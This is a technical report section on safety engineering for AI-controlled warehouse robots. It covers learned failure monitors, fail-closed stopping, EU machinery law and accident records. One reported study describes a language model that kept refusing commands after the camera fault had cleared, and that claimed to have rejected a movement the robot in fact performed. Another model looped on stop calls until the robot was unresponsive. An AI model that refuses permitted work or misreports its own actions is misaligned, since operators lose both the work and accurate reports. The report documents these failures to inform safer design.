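Rules can depend on what a box contains. Li and colleagues describe systems that use a language model to translate instructions into signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold over time. A rule for the warehouse might require that whenever the robot carries a corrosive product, the gripper stays below one metre until it has put the box down. Software can check such a rule quickly and exactly. But the translation may be wrong, and the rule won't apply if the inventory lists the drain cleaner as detergent.

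Simple numerical limits, such as a speed cap, are also poor at telling whether a robot is doing its task correctly. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) tested three robot-control models in simulation with checks that took about 13 microseconds. Gupta measured how well each signal separated failed attempts from successful ones using AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Breaches of a speed limit scored between 0.41 and 0.69, so for some models they were no better than guessing. A count of how often the robot reversed direction scored between 0.79 and 0.93. Many failed movements were smooth and within the limits but aimed at the wrong thing. These results are no reason to drop the speed cap, which is meant to reduce injury rather than predict failure.

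A vision-language model can judge whether a plan makes sense, but it is slow. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, found that Robometer, a four-billion-parameter model that estimates a robot's progress on its task, took 0.55 seconds per judgement. At 1.2 m/s, the base would travel 66 centimetres in that time. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports a learned filter that accepts safety rules in ordinary language, but it took more than four times its limit of 50 milliseconds. The simulator paused while the filter ran, whereas activity in a real warehouse would continue.

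Judges also make mistakes. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) paired a fast check for erratic movement with a slower vision-language judge. The fast check caught 99% of erratic failures, and the pair caught every failure, including those where the robot moved smoothly but made no progress. But adding the judge raised the false alarm rate to 13%. In one version, the judge reported a failure just because the time limit had been reached. The tests used models that are now about two years old, so newer judges may do better.

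Even a more capable judge could miss the same hazards as the planner, because the two were trained on similar data or use the same camera. The judge is most useful for plans that the robot can delay for a few seconds, and for hazards where an integrator has measured the judge's errors separately from the planner's.

### Learned failure monitors

A learned failure monitor checks the AI core during a task for signs that the attempt is going wrong. Several recent designs use the VLA's internal activity, which requires almost no extra computation because the model has already produced it.

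Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a linear formula that uses π0.5's activity to estimate how much of a task remains. Their monitor raises an alarm if the estimated progress falls too far behind that of a typical successful attempt. It is trained only on successes, so nobody has to make a robot fail repeatedly. Each check takes 0.026 milliseconds.

*OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tracks which objects influence the model's movements. If the instruction is to put a bowl in a drawer, the bowl and the drawer should matter most, in roughly the same order as in a successful attempt. The monitor stops the robot when the pattern differs from this for three seconds in a row.

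*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) looks for internal features associated with failure and reports results for two tasks on a real robot.

| Monitor | Test | Failures caught | False alarms | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwish and colleagues | Simulation, four VLAs | 87–100% | 3–5% of successful attempts | Median of 5–12 seconds into a 20-second attempt |
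| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Simulation, six tasks | 64% | Threshold set at 5% | On average, 60% of the way through |
| *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures* | Real robot, stove task | 8 of 11 | 1 in 8 successful attempts | Median of 2 seconds before the operator stopped the robot |
| *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures* | Real robot, cup task | 8 of 14 | 1 | Not stated |

The results on real robots are weaker and much less certain. One false alarm in eight successful attempts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 50%. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 120 attempts on a real arm, where their monitor reached an AUROC of 0.78 at telling failed moments from successful ones. It scored 0.92 on moving an open bag of sweets but only 0.26 on pouring coffee beans, worse than guessing. When they left tasks out of the monitor's training, it scored 0.84 on pouring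 the beans. Differences this large are perhaps unsurprising with 20 attempts per task, but they make it hard to predict how a monitor will perform on boxes.

The failures that these monitors miss are often physical. In most of the failures that Darwish and colleagues' monitor missed, the robot attended to the right object but didn't grasp it properly. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spilled beans take up too little of the image to change the model's activity much. A slow leak from a bottle would probably be just as hard to detect. On the cup task, the real-robot monitor caught all six failures on the second cup. It missed all four on the first cup because those attempts ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned.

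Monitors that read the AI core's activity have two further limits. If the VLA does not register a kneeling picker, its activity may contain no sign of the picker for the monitor to find. The monitors also predict whether the robot will finish its task, not whether it will hurt someone, and a robot can deliver its box on time but strike a picker with its elbow on the way.

Integrators who use a hosted model may not be able to read its internal activity, but they could monitor its commands. The number of direction reversals, for example, was the best of Gupta's signals for all three models. The model's own uncertainty is less dependable. Darwish and colleagues found that, under the same stopping rule, it caught 15% of failures for OpenVLA and 91% for π0.5.

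### What needless stops cost

Suppose 200 warehouse robots each move 40 boxes an hour, and a monitor wrongly stops 4% of the attempts that would have succeeded. If nearly all attempts would succeed, that is about 320 needless stops an hour. Eight helpers would each have to handle 40 an hour, or one every 90 seconds. Frequent stops waste time and give a shift manager a reason to weaken the monitor's settings.

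Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated how many false alarms a monitor can afford. They saved a simulation at many points in each attempt, then restarted it from the same point to compare carrying on with a scripted recovery. They also worked out the cost of stopping and starting the task again. For that response, the break-even rate of false alarms is:

f* = [p / (1 − p)] × [d × c × (T − t)] / (Δ + C)

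Here p is the share of attempts that fail, and d is the share of those failures that trigger an alarm. The cost of one time step is c, T is the length of a failed attempt and t is when the alarm comes, so the second bracket is the average time saved per failure. Δ is the extra cost of resetting a successful attempt, and C is the average cost of completing a task without a monitor.

The calculation assigns a cost of 1 to a reset and 0.1 to a typical successful attempt. For a simple monitor that raised an alarm when the arm stopped making progress, the formula gives a break-even rate of 0.159 × 0.079 / 1.241, or about 1%. The monitor's actual rate was 7.25%, so it cost more than it saved. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the start would break even at only 2.0% to 3.3%. A timer that stopped every attempt at step 168 did better than the progress monitor but still cost slightly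 more than never stopping.

The alarms also tended to come late. In more than half of the failures where the comparison was possible, every monitor raised its alarm after the last point at which the robot still had a reasonable chance of finishing without help. Tuning was also unreliable. One type of monitor, set to a false alarm rate of 5%, had a rate of 26.5% on new attempts.

These calculations leave out injury and damage. In the simulation, robots failed only by running out of time, so an alarm could save only the time remaining. In a warehouse, an alarm that prevented injury or damage would be worth far more. If each failure also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and the alarm always came before the damage, the progress monitor's break-even false-alarm rate would rise from 1% to about 11%. Its actual rate of 7.25% would then be acceptable. An integrator therefore needs separate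 alarm thresholds for low-risk items such as tissues and hazardous ones such as drain cleaner, and evidence that the alarm comes early enough to prevent the damage.

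## Stopping safely when the model, a sensor or a connection fails

An action gate needs current sensor readings, and a planner on a supplier's servers needs a working connection. The warehouse robot can lose the readings or the connection while it drives at 1.2 metres per second with a box of drain cleaner in its grippers. A robot is fail-closed if it withholds an action and then moves to a safe state whenever a required check fails, is missing or arrives late.

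### The fail-closed sequence

For the warehouse robot, the sequence has five steps:

1. Detect the fault. The safety layer finds that a signal is missing, late or invalid. An invalid signal might be a joint reading that puts the arm a metre from where it was a millisecond earlier.
2. Withhold the command. The safety layer blocks new commands from the AI core and deletes any that are waiting.
3. Enter a safe state. The base brakes and the arms stop, usually with the box still in the grippers.
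4. Hold that state. The brakes stay on even if the signal returns a moment later.
5. Restart only under stated conditions, for example that the scanner has worked for ten seconds and the aisle is empty.

If the waiting commands stayed in the queue, the robot could carry out an old movement as soon as the connection returned.

The usual way to detect a lost signal is a heartbeat, a short message that one device sends another at regular intervals. A watchdog timer counts down and restarts each time a heartbeat arrives. If it reaches zero, it triggers the stop.

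Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes a stricter heartbeat for the four-legged robot Spot. The robot sends a number, and the device at the other end must return it with every binary digit flipped, so that 0110 becomes 1001. A wrong answer does not reset the timer, so a crashed program that keeps repeating its last message cannot keep the motors on. However, the developer chooses the timeout, which for one type of device can be as long as 65,530 seconds, or about 18 hours. Since software version 3.3, developers can also run Spot without this service. An integrator should check the actual settings, because a heartbeat alone does not ensure that the robot will stop in time.

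A heartbeat signal shows that a device is running, but not that its data is current. A camera's computer may send heartbeats on time while the camera is frozen on a picture of an empty aisle. Any age limit on readings therefore has to count from when the measurement was taken, not when the message arrived. A robot moving at 1.2 metres per second travels 60 centimetres in the half second after an image is taken. Several identical frames in a row are also a sign of a frozen camera, because real images contain some noise.

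The software must also distinguish "no obstacle" from "no reading". The European Union's Machinery Regulation makes this a legal requirement for protective devices such as laser scanners. Under point 1.4.3 of Annex III, the absence or failure of a component must stop the moving parts or prevent them from starting.

### How far the robot travels

Suppose the scanner's signal disappears while the robot is driving at 1.2 m/s. The watchdog takes 0.10 seconds to detect the loss, and the brakes take another 0.05 seconds to respond. With braking of 1.6 m/s², the distance is:

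d = 1.2 × (0.10 + 0.05) + 1.2² / (2 × 1.6) = 0.18 + 0.45 = 0.63 metres

The robot covers that distance without a working scanner, so its last valid reading must have shown enough clear space. During the 0.90-second stop, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.44 metres. The robot and the person together close 2.07 metres, so the clear space must be at least 2.27 metres with a 0.2-metre margin. The 2.55-metre separation distance calculated earlier is enough, provided that the 0.10-second timeout starts at the last valid measurement. With a one-second timeout, the robot alone would travel 1.71 metres.

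Very short timeouts cause needless stops. Suppose a ceiling camera sends the robot 25 frames a second by radio, and the network loses one frame in 1,000. A timeout of 0.10 seconds tolerates one lost frame but not two in a row. The camera sends 720,000 frames in an eight-hour shift, so lost frames would stop the robot about 0.7 times per shift (720,000 × 0.001²). Raising the timeout to 0.14 seconds would reduce this to about one stop in 1,400 shifts and add only 5 centimetres of travel before the robot stops. Radio interference often destroys several frames in a row, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

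### Losing the AI model

A hosted planner often takes seconds to respond, so a 0.10-second timeout would stop the robot constantly. The robot can wait longer because the scanner and brakes protect pickers in the meantime. An integrator might allow five seconds without a response, as long as the robot only continues a step that the decision gate has already approved. The same timer would also stop the robot after a server fault or if the supplier had shut down the model.

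If the planner stops responding, a VLA running on the robot's own computer could still put the box down. But it could also keep following an instruction that the planner can no longer cancel, so each instruction needs an expiry time.

One way to handle a sensor failure is to tell the AI core to stop the robot. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) tested this approach with four language models that controlled a humanoid by calling tools. The main experiment used text and artificial sensor readings. One of the five safety rules required the model to call a stop function if the camera disconnected.

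The models were far too slow for that job. The three cloud models took a median of 3.7 to 5.9 seconds to complete an operator's command, depending on the model and how much of the conversation it received. In 3.7 seconds, the warehouse robot travels more than four metres. A small model on a local computer took 1.26 seconds at best, but it broke the safety rules much more often.

In an early run, Gemini 2.5 Flash faced a disconnected camera, a nearby person and a pushy operator all at once. It called the stop function hundreds of times without finishing its reply, which left the robot unresponsive. Bajrami and colleagues then limited the models to 20 calls per command, and Gemini still reached the limit 21 times. In four of five sessions with the full conversation history, GPT-4o-mini kept refusing commands after the camera was reconnected because it still treated the camera as disconnected.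 In another case, it replied that it had rejected a movement that the robot had carried out.

These models are well behind the current ones, which would probably make fewer such mistakes and may also be faster. Even so, Bajrami and colleagues have a good case for putting time-critical rules in a simple program on the robot, along with a watchdog that can interrupt the model. An integrator can calculate that program's longest response time, which is very hard to do for a language model on someone else's server.

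### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains them for a robot arm.

| Category | Motor power | How the robot stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Removed immediately | Each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its planned path |
| 1 | Removed once the robot has stopped | The arm slows down along its planned path |
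| 2 | Stays on | The arm slows down under control and the motors remain powered |

A category 1 stop usually suits the warehouse robot better than a category 0 stop because controlled braking is less likely to shake a bottle loose, but it depends on a working controller. Universal Robots uses a category 0 stop when one of its robots exceeds a safety limit or when the safety-related part of the robot's control system has a fault.

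The safety layer can combine braking with a power cut. It first sends the robot a braking command, then opens the relay in the motors' power supply one second later. Braking from 1.2 m/s takes 0.75 seconds, so if the controller is working, the robot has already stopped when the power goes off. If the controller has crashed, the relay still cuts the power, but the robot travels further before stopping. The integrator has to include that extra distance in the worst-case stopping distance.

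"Protective stop" and "emergency stop" describe the purpose of a stop, and either can use category 0 or category 1. A protective stop is part of the robot's normal safeguarding. In an example from ABB's *Robot stopping functions*, a safety-rated sensor detects a person and signals the controller to stop the robot. An emergency stop is a backup for a person to use when something has gone wrong, and ABB warns against using it in place of safeguards. A picker who is looking at a shelf, for example, will not press a button in time. Category 2 is unsuitable for an emergency stop, according to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*.

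The input a protective stop is wired to determines the modes in which it works. ABB's *Protective stop and emergency stop* lists some inputs that work only in automatic mode and others that also work in manual mode. If an integrator connected a scanner to an automatic-only input, the scanner would not protect a technician programming the arm in manual mode.

### When cutting the power is dangerous

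Cutting power stops the motors but does not remove the energy stored in a raised load, a stretched material or a hot object. Control Design describes steel mills that hold metal sheet under high tension. If power is cut immediately, the sheet stays under tension and may break. A category 1 stop can reduce the tension gradually.

The warehouse robot has similar problems on a smaller scale. Its arms sink when the motors switch off unless the lift has a brake that engages without power. A suction gripper may drop its box when the pump stops. Brakes can also cause harm by holding an arm in place while it pins a picker against a shelf. A robot that stops while holding a hot pan can still burn someone.

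Legged robots need power to stay upright. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* warns that Spot drops when its motors suddenly lose power and recommends letting the robot settle before cutting power. Developers can cause a drop by accident if they change the stop service's configuration while the motors are on, because this cuts the power abruptly.

A falling humanoid can release far more energy than the 20-kilogram arm discussed earlier, which carried 40 joules at its highest speed. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, put the average humanoid at 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms. If a uniform rod of that height and mass toppled from an upright position, it would release about 530 joules, and its upper end would hit the floor at nearly 7 metres per second. Locking the joints is a conventional safe state for an arm bolted to the floor, but Prather and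 Keller point out that a humanoid locked in one pose can still topple.

Documented injuries from falling humanoids are hard to find, perhaps because few of these robots have worked close to people. The rear-end collisions during the Wuhan robotaxi outage are better evidence that a planned stop can do harm.

### Alternatives to switching off

The safest response depends on the robot's body, its load and which parts still work.

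| Response | When it helps | What it requires | Danger it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold still | A stable robot has a secure grip on its load | Brakes and grippers that hold without power | The robot blocks an exit or keeps someone pinned |
| Lower the load | The load is raised or hot | Power, joint sensors and a clear surface | The arm crushes a hand underneath |
| Sit down | A legged robot may lose its balance | Enough power and control to finish the movement | A leg traps someone's foot |
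| Retreat | The robot has stopped in a bad place or lost its signal | A route that is still clear | The robot drives past people without supervision |
| Continue slowly | The planner has failed but the scanner and controller work | Local control and working safety functions | The robot follows an outdated instruction |

Spot's stop service can cut power immediately or have the robot try to stop and sit down first. According to Boston Dynamics' *AutoReturn Service*, a robot that loses communication can also walk back along its earlier path. If it still has no contact when it finishes, it begins its normal response to a lost connection.

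Boston Dynamics limits this retreat by straight-line distance from where it starts, and warns that the robot may travel unexpected distances on its own. The warning applies especially to warehouses. If a robot has gone up one 10-metre aisle and down the next, three metres away, then with a 12-metre limit it could retrace all 23 metres of its route and pass pickers in both aisles.

The warehouse robot should probably hold still by default, and move a short distance aside if it is blocking a fire exit. It should lower a raised box only if its sensors can confirm that nobody is underneath. If the scanner has failed, the robot cannot confirm that, so the grippers and lift must be able to hold the box without power until a person arrives.

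### EU rules on stopping and lost connections

Point 1.2.4 of Annex III requires a control that brings a machine safely to a complete stop. Stop commands must take priority over start commands, and once the hazardous functions have stopped, the machine must cut the energy supply to the motors concerned. If the power stays on for operational reasons, the machine must monitor and maintain the stopped condition. Stopping with the power on in this way resembles a monitored category 2 stop, although the Annex does not use the IEC categories here.

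An emergency stop must end the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks. Releasing the button may allow a restart but must not restart the robot by itself. Stop controls must also halt related equipment, such as a conveyor that feeds boxes to the robot, if leaving it running would be dangerous.

For the travelling function of mobile machines, point 3.3.3 applies instead of point 1.2.4. It requires safe braking for every load, speed, surface and slope that the manufacturer allows. The integrator of the warehouse robot would therefore apply point 1.2.4 to the arms and point 3.3.3 to the base. A braking test with empty grippers on a dry floor would cover only a small part of the required conditions.

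Under point 1.2.6 of the Annex, an interruption or fluctuation in the power supply or network connection, or its return after an interruption, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The machine must not start unexpectedly, and a failure must not prevent it from stopping after a stop command. Moving parts and pieces that the machine is holding must not fall or be ejected. The Annex does not require a robot to stop whenever it loses its network connection, so continued operation can be lawful if it is safe. Stopping does not meet the requirement if the robot stops somewhere dangerous.

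Point 3.2.4 requires autonomous mobile machines to have a remote supervisory function "where relevant", and the machine must not be able to operate when that function is inactive. If a lost connection makes the function inactive, the robot presumably has to stop working, even if its local model could carry on. The integrator should settle with the body that assesses the machine whether the robot may continue slowly after losing its connection.

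### The ban on falling parts and legged robots

A wheeled robot can meet the ban on falling parts with brakes and a gripper that stays closed without power. If a humanoid loses power, the whole robot is likely to fall, along with anything it is holding. That alone would breach point 1.2.6 on a strict reading. A fall inside an empty fenced area might be acceptable if the point is read more loosely, as aiming to prevent hazardous situations. The wording favours the strict reading because it has no exception for empty areas.

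A backup battery could give a humanoid time to sit down after its main supply fails. Point 1.2.4 allows an emergency stop to trigger such protective movements where necessary. But the battery cannot help if a knee motor or the balance software has failed. Prather and Keller argue that designers of actively balanced robots can reduce the risk of falling but cannot eliminate the hazard.

Prather and Keller also doubt that performance levels and safety integrity levels are sufficient for balance. Those scales rely partly on dangerous failures per hour, but a robot may fall because of a push, a wet floor or an awkward load even when every component works. They suggest measuring how often the robot keeps or recovers its balance in defined tests. They add that recovery can itself create a hazard, since a robot that throws out a leg to steady itself may hit someone.

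One illustrative design uses a zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height, adjusted for its speed and direction. When a person enters, the robot would keep both feet on the ground and adopt a pose that would make it fall away from them. For an average humanoid, the zone would extend at least 1.63 metres. An integrator would need a larger zone for a robot that carries loads, because a falling box could land further away. Other options include airbags and an overhead frame that catches the robot.

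ISO is writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. It is still a committee draft. The standards specialist Carole Franklin told ZDNet Korea that the standard has to address falls after a loss of power, which are a new safety element. The draft would not cover the warehouse robot's wheeled base if the base stays upright when switched off.

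The draft, Part 1 of the standard, does not cover integrating these robots into applications, which ISO plans to address in a separate Part 2. It also excludes hazards from handling dangerous loads such as acids and bases. If a humanoid carrying drain cleaner fell, the bottles could burst next to a picker, so integrators would need to assess that hazard separately.

### Restarting

Under point 1.2.3, a person must normally operate a control deliberately to restart a machine, whatever caused the stop. A machine in automatic mode may restart without intervention if this does not lead to a hazardous situation. The accident with the cleaned reflector showed that a returning sensor signal does not prove that everyone is out of the machine's reach.

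The warehouse robot therefore needs different restart conditions for different kinds of stop. After two lost camera frames, it could restart by itself once the readings are current and the scanner shows a clear area. After an emergency stop, someone should check the robot, release the button and then give a separate start command. A collision or a leaking bottle calls for an inspection before the robot restarts. In every case, the planner should receive a fresh view of the scene, because the box the robot was about to lift may have moved.

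Spot's stop service separates permission to move from the command to move. The motors can receive power only after every registered device has checked in on time and withdrawn its stop request, and even then they do not switch on automatically. Under the EU rules on remote supervision, a supervisor may start an autonomous mobile machine remotely only when they can see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are operational. So a remote helper whose video has frozen should not be able to restart the warehouse robot.

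### Gemini Robotics ER 2's halt and resume

Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. Parada explains that the model calls safety tools when someone comes too close. This is useful, especially because a planner can account for things a scanner cannot, such as whether a picker is about to step into the robot's path.

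The stop demonstrated by Hansen and Xu is not safety-rated. A safety-rated stop needs a proven worst-case response time and failure rate, and Hansen and Xu give no stopping distance, response time or number of trials. Google DeepMind's ban on safety-critical uses of ER 2 also applies here.

If a robot keeps moving until the model sends a stop call, a failed connection can leave it moving because the call never arrives. A fail-closed design instead lets the robot move only while it keeps receiving valid permission, and stops it when that permission no longer arrives.

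In the demonstration, resuming is more dangerous than stopping. Stopping for a shadow delays the warehouse by a few seconds, but if ER 2 fails to detect a picker kneeling behind the robot and classifies the area as clear, it restarts the robot next to someone who thinks it has stopped. An integrator could let ER 2 request a stop at any time, but should require safety-rated sensors covering the whole area, including the floor behind the robot, to show that the area is clear before the robot moves again.

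## Records for reconstructing what the robot did

Suppose the warehouse robot stops 35 centimetres from a picker. Before anyone restarts it, someone has to find out why it came so close and whether the other 199 robots could do the same. The picker can describe the last second or two, but nearly everything else has to come from records the integrator planned before the robot went into service.

Investigators will want to know three things:

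- what the robot sensed and did
- why the system allowed it
- which software and settings the robot had at the time

The robot's movements, the limits that applied to it, and any changes to those limits each need their own records. Even a perfect video of the robot driving past a stack of pallets does not show which speed limits applied, or whether someone had changed them the night before.

### What the robot estimated and what was true

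A robot's log contains its estimate of the world, which may be wrong. If the robot's map shows an empty aisle, the log will too, even if pallets are blocking the aisle. The log can also be wrong about the robot's own movement. If the wheels lock and slide on a wet floor, the encoders record a speed of zero while the robot is still moving.

Or defines a silent failure in a way that keeps the estimate and the truth apart. Let M = 1 if the gate would have authorised the action had it known the true state of the world, and V = 1 if the evidence it had was good enough to act on. A silent failure occurs when:

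the gate authorises the action, and M = 0 or V = 0

Investigators can usually work out V from the robot's own records, but for M they need an outside source, such as a ceiling camera, a tape measure or a witness.

Under this definition, a robot that drives down an aisle using a map too old to rely on has failed even if the aisle is empty. An integrator can therefore search the records of 200 robots for cases where V = 0 and find the fault before anyone steps into the aisle.

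### The fields of an authorisation record

An authorisation record describes one proposed action and what the system did about it. Or writes it as:

ξ = (o, a, s, C, e, ρ, f)

Here o stands for the observations so far, a for the proposed action, s for the estimated state and C for the set of active constraints. The evidence on whether the estimate is reliable, such as the health of a sensor or the age of a map, is e. The decision is ρ, and f is the fallback, if the system used one. A fuller version adds the times of the proposal, the decision and the point of no return, along with software versions and reason codes. The record is meant as a way to compare systems, not as a standard, and Or treats the smallest record that still allows a reconstruction as an open problem.

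This near miss is invented, but it builds on Or's example of an outdated map. At 09:15, workers leave a stack of pallets at the side of aisle 7, where it hides a gap in the shelving. A site rule limits the robot to 0.3 metres per second wherever someone could step out unseen, and the action gate looks up those blind spots on the map. At 10:42, a picker steps out from behind the pallets 1.1 metres ahead of the robot and freezes. The scanner triggers a stop. The robot is moving at 1.2 metres per second and needs 0.75 metres to stop, so it halts 35 centimetres from the picker. At 0.3 metres per second, it would have stopped a metre away.

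This is the record of the gate's last approval before the picker appeared:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observations | Laser scan and camera image from 10:42:17.10, with pallets at the left edge of the image |
| Proposed action | Drive at 1.2 m/s for 50 milliseconds |
| Estimated state | Aisle 7, path clear for 6 metres, no blind spots |
| Active constraints | Maximum 1.2 m/s; maximum 0.3 m/s at blind spots; stopping distance within clear path |
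| Evidence | Scanner and camera working; map made at 06:00 |
| Decision | Authorise |
| Fallback | None |
| Versions | Models and gate program unchanged for three weeks; gate settings version 14, installed at 21:30 the previous evening |
| Synchronised time | Proposed at 10:42:17.14, approved at 17.15, sent to the motors at 17.16; clocks agree to within 5 milliseconds |

The map was more than three hours older than the pallets, so it could not have shown the blind spot. The gate's evidence included the map's age, but no active constraint used it. Investigators compare the settings and find that version 13 rejected any map older than 30 minutes, but someone left this limit out of version 14. They now know to restore the limit on every robot with version 14.

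Without the evidence field, the record would show only that the robot's estimate contained no blind spot, and the cause would be uncertain. The map might have been old. It might have been only ten minutes old but missing the pallets because nobody had reported them. The robot might also have misjudged its position and looked up the wrong stretch of aisle. The missing age limit in version 14 would look suspicious, but having the limit would have made no difference if the map was ten minutes old. An integrator who restored the limit and restarted the fleet could be fixing the wrong fault.

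Clocks should be synchronised because the evidence comes from several devices. If the ceiling camera's clock is 0.3 seconds out, investigators' estimate of where the robot was when the picker appeared could be off by 36 centimetres, which is more than the gap that remained when the robot stopped. A safety layer with its own clock should log the difference between that clock and the others at regular intervals.

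### What EU law requires

In point 1.2.1 of Annex III, the European Union sets two retention periods for different kinds of data.

The one-year period applies to machines with "self-evolving" behaviour that operate with some autonomy. Their control systems must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems and retain it for one year after collection. The gate's approval in aisle 7 would fall under this rule if the gate performs a safety function. The planner's choice of aisle probably would not, because the integrator has given the planner no safety function. The rule does not specify which fields to record or how often, so an integrator could arguably comply by recording far less than the table above lists.

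It is also unclear whether a robot counts as self-evolving if its model stops learning before installation. Recital 55 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving" from third-party assessment if it only executes programmed functions. A fixed VLA cannot learn on site, but nobody programmed its functions in the ordinary sense. Keeping the data is a small burden compared with losing a dispute over this classification after an accident.

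The five-year period applies to machinery in general. It covers interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine goes on the market or into service, and it runs from each upload. CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a draft European standard for these requirements, defines an intervention as an action or event that changes software or data and thereby the machine's behaviour. Opening a safety gate does not count. By the same logic, the log should include the installation of settings version 14 but not the near miss. It would probably also omit the old map, since the draft's log covers only interventions that affect the safety-related control system.

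If the picker had been injured and brought a claim three years later, the five-year log could still show the robot's settings, but the data on the gate's decisions under those settings might be gone.

Both sets of records are "exclusively" for showing a competent national authority, on its reasoned request, that the machine conforms to the Annex. These provisions therefore give no access to an injured picker, an insurer or a union safety representative. The Regulation gives no direct reason for this limit. The closest is recital 81, under which the traceability of machinery data should respect confidentiality rules that protect manufacturers. An integrator that wants to use the same data for its own investigations would be wise to keep a separate accident record, with its purpose and users set out in a contract, to avoid disputes over whether "exclusively" rules out that use.

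Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, an opinion article, imagines a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record of why. It objects to a May 2026 change that removed machinery from the directly applicable high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act, and argues that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent duties. That argument is somewhat overstated for records, because the one-year rule would cover the brake if it counts as self-evolving. Even then, the rule would not entitle the forklift driver to see the data.

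Official guidance is further along for the five-year log than for the one-year rule. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission's expert group endorsed on 5 November 2026 a chapter that covers the log. The guide's editors have not yet agreed on their text about AI-based safety functions, where an explanation of the one-year rule would most naturally belong.

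### Event recorders for robots and vehicles

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box", a robot's equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) called for it to store the internal states of a robot's ethical governor, the component that judges whether an action is acceptable, so that an investigator could find out why the robot made a wrong decision. The paper left open what else to record, how often, for how long and how to protect privacy.

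A later framework, *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), describes a rugged unit that continuously records and time-stamps sensor inputs, motor commands and internal status. When the unit is full, new data overwrite the oldest. Aircraft and vehicle recorders work the same way. A flight recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's event recorder may hold as little as 30 seconds.

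A 30-second recording would show the picker stepping out and the robot braking, but it would miss the two events that explain the near miss, the creation of the map at 06:00 and the settings change at 21:30. A 17-hour recording would include both, but not the last change to the gate program, three weeks earlier. Robots need to store images for a short time and records of changes to software, settings and maps for much longer.

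Deciding what to save is also easier in cars. The jolt of a crash can trigger the recorder, whereas a near miss may be hard to distinguish from any other stop. The warehouse robot could save a minute of images around every protective stop, but this would still miss the silent failures in which nobody was in the way.

Vehicle recorders have a formal standard, IEEE 1616, revised in 2021. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) is a draft open standard for robot recorders from the UK research project RoboTIPS, and it cites IEEE 1616. The draft is for social robots, so a warehouse integrator would have to add records of loads, braking and safety settings.

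RoboTIPS also staged accidents to test how an investigation would work. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) had volunteers act out an accident involving a powered upper-body frame worn by one of them. Other volunteers then interviewed the injured person and the witnesses, and compared their accounts with the black box data. A role play cannot establish how often such data would reveal the cause of a real accident. Using both sources is still reasonable, because witnesses can report some of what the robot's sensors missed.

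### Storage, tampering and access

If each authorisation record takes 2 kilobytes and the gate makes 20 decisions a second, an eight-hour shift produces about 1.2 gigabytes of records, and a year of 250 shifts produces about 290 gigabytes. Four cameras recording 0.5 megabytes a second each would produce 50 times as much, or more than 14 terabytes per robot per year. An integrator can therefore keep every decision for a year, but probably not every image.

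If a robot goes back to work after an accident at 18:00 on Friday, a 25-hour recorder will have overwritten the images of the accident by Saturday evening, before an investigator arrives on Monday. Copying the recorder's data should be a condition for restarting the robot, and the copy should include the gate's settings and the map.

The people with access to the records may also have reasons to change them. Whoever left the age limit out of version 14 would benefit if the log showed a newer map. One protection is a hash chain, in which the recorder calculates a short code, called a hash, from each record and the previous record's hash. If someone alters an old record, every later hash stops matching. A person who controls the whole recorder could recalculate the chain, so the robot should send its latest hash every few minutes to a party that neither the operator nor the integrator controls.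 The chain reveals changes made after a reading is recorded, but not whether a faulty sensor produced a false reading in the first place.

CENELEC's draft accepts physical evidence of tampering, such as broken seals and scratch marks, as well as digital records. According to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, which describes a final draft that was out for a vote in October 2026, manufacturers must provide physical evidence where digital recording is not reasonably possible. Digital logs must be readable and come with instructions for interpreting them. If a manufacturer uses a binary format, its documentation must let third parties write their own converter. This is important in a dispute, because the company under suspicion may otherwise be the only one able to read the log.

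ABB's *What machine builders need to know about the EU Machinery Regulation* adds that, under the standard, each machine or component keeps a record of the latest intervention in each category, such as safety parameters. The latest entry is not enough for an investigation. If a shift manager shrinks the scanner's zone on Monday and restores it on Friday, that entry shows only the restoration. The integrator therefore has to make sure the full five-year history is kept.

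Camera records show pickers at work all day, and EU data protection law does not let employers keep such footage for longer than they need it. For routine decisions, the robot can record only people's positions and distances, and keep images only from around the time it stops. Blurring faces also helps, but it may remove evidence, such as whether the picker saw the robot coming. Pickers have good reason to fear that a manager will use safety footage to measure how fast they work. An agreement with staff should rule that out and say who can open the images after an accident, including the injured person's representative. The same agreement should be in place with the model supplier, because the integrator can get the supplier's logs only by contract.

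### Whether a model's explanation is evidence

Planners that work in language often write out their reasoning, but the 2026 tests described in earlier sections give investigators little support for treating it as the cause of a movement.

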